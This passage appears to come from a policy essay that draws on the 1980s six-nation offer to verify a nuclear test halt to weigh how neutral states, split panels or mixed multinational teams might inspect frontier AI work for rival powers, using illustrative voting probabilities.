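A group of states might succeed even if no single state is suitable. In the mid-1980s the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania tried to help the superpowers stop nuclear testing. The group included Greece, a NATO member, and India, which was close to Moscow.

The Soviet Union had stopped its nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. That October, the six leaders asked both countries for a 12-month halt and said they were ready to help arrange third-party verification if that was a stumbling block, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). Their help would include seismic instruments in their own countries. An underground explosion sends vibrations through the earth, so distant stations can often detect it without anyone visiting the test site.

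Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, urged Ronald Reagan to accept. He suggested that American inspectors could visit Soviet test sites if the instruments left any ambiguity (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*). Washington refused to link inspections to a halt in testing, citing the difficulty of monitoring and its plans to update American nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Opens Drive on Arms Control*). Neutral instruments could help only with the monitoring.

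In March 1986, Reagan made a counter-offer, inviting Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine an American measuring system called CORRTEX and monitor a planned test (Reagan Library, 1986). In this system, the blast crushes a cable buried near the bomb, and the speed of the crushing indicates the size of the explosion. CORRTEX would help to enforce two unratified treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests. It could not verify a halt to testing, because it needs an explosion to measure.

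The six leaders met in Ixtapa, Mexico, that August and made their offer more specific, proposing, for example, temporary monitoring stations at the test sites. In a letter to Gorbachev, *Mensaje de los Jefes de Estado y de Gobierno* (Alfonsín, Papandreu and Gandhi, 1986), the six invited him to send experts to meet with theirs and the Americans'. In a parallel letter to Reagan with the same title, they thanked him for his detailed ideas on testing.

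Later that month Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing, in a statement reproduced in Atomwaffen A-Z's *Dritte Verlängerung des einseitigen Atomtest-Moratoriums der UdSSR* (1986). Moscow also tried to keep the group on its side. In a memo that December, Zaykov, Chebrikov and other senior Soviet officials (1986) recommended telling the six about a forthcoming decision before it became public. But the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

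Doubts about the six countries' skills may have played a small part. In the UK Parliament debate *Nuclear Weapon Testing Moratorium*, Lord Mayhew suggested that there were "very much more authoritative experts on verification". This was unfair to Sweden, whose seismologists were among the best in the world. The six countries' skills were probably not the main obstacle. As Time reported, instruments outside the Soviet Union could already detect most underground explosions. Peace Magazine's *Recent Months in Review*, which was sympathetic to the peace movement, reported that American officials were relying less on verification to argue against a halt.

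The offer failed mainly because one power did not want the commitment the six offered to verify. The other power did want it, so it gave up little by welcoming neutral monitors, and doing so made its rival look stubborn. If Beijing welcomed Brazilian inspectors and Washington refused them, or the reverse, the welcome would be weak evidence of whether Brazil was a good inspector.

When the superpowers did agree on monitoring, they used their own people. American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the two treaties limiting the size of tests finally came into force in 1990. The history of the six is only a weak argument against neutral AI inspectors, because there has been no case in which both powers wanted a deal and asked a group of outsiders to check it.

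### One state, a split panel or a mixed team

Each power could pick half the members of a group, as the two sides did in Korea, or inspectors from several countries acceptable to both could work as one team. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the evidence of a violation is strong enough that a fair-minded member would vote to report it 90% of the time, while a member chosen by the accused power would do so only 10% of the time.

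A single neutral state would report the violation 90% of the time. It can't deadlock, but it faces all the pressure alone. If threats made it back down half the time, it would report the violation only 45% of the time.

If each power chose two members of a four-member panel and three votes were needed, the panel would report the violation only about 16% of the time, even if the accuser's two members were perfectly fair. The accused power's two members could block a finding by voting together. Adding a fifth, neutral member would raise the reporting rate to about 78%. That member would decide most close cases, so the powers would fight hard over the appointment.

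The United States and Iran set up a tribunal this way in 1981 to settle financial claims against each other. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and the other three come from third countries. If the members can't agree on those three, an outside authority appoints them, so neither government can leave the seats empty. The tribunal has dealt with nearly 4,000 claims, although in 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague they considered biased. But it decides cases about money, and its members don't need access to either country's secrets.

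If a mixed team of five neutral members needed three votes to report the violation, it would do so about 99% of the time. If one power frightened two members into always voting no, the team would still report it 73% of the time. These figures, like the earlier ones for two laboratories, are calculated as if members made unrelated mistakes, so a real team would do somewhat worse.

The two powers would still have to agree on the five countries. They could start with a list of nine and each strike two. If the list were the eight candidates discussed so far plus Indonesia, China might strike India and Singapore, and the United States might strike Malaysia and Brazil. That would leave Switzerland, Austria, Ireland, the UAE and Indonesia. China might then complain that three of the five were European, so the list would need a better regional balance from the start.

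A mixed team would also ease the shortage of skills. In the earlier example, each of five countries would have to find only 12 of the 60 frontier engineers, which is difficult but far more realistic than finding all 60 in Zurich. A split panel could find them even more easily because the United States and China could nominate their own experts, but each would then have to admit its rival's engineers.

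A single state could keep secrets more easily than a team of several states. If each country had a 5% chance of leaking what its inspectors learned, five countries would have a 23% chance of at least one leak. The team could reduce this risk by showing each secret only to the members who needed it, but then some members would vote on evidence they had not seen.
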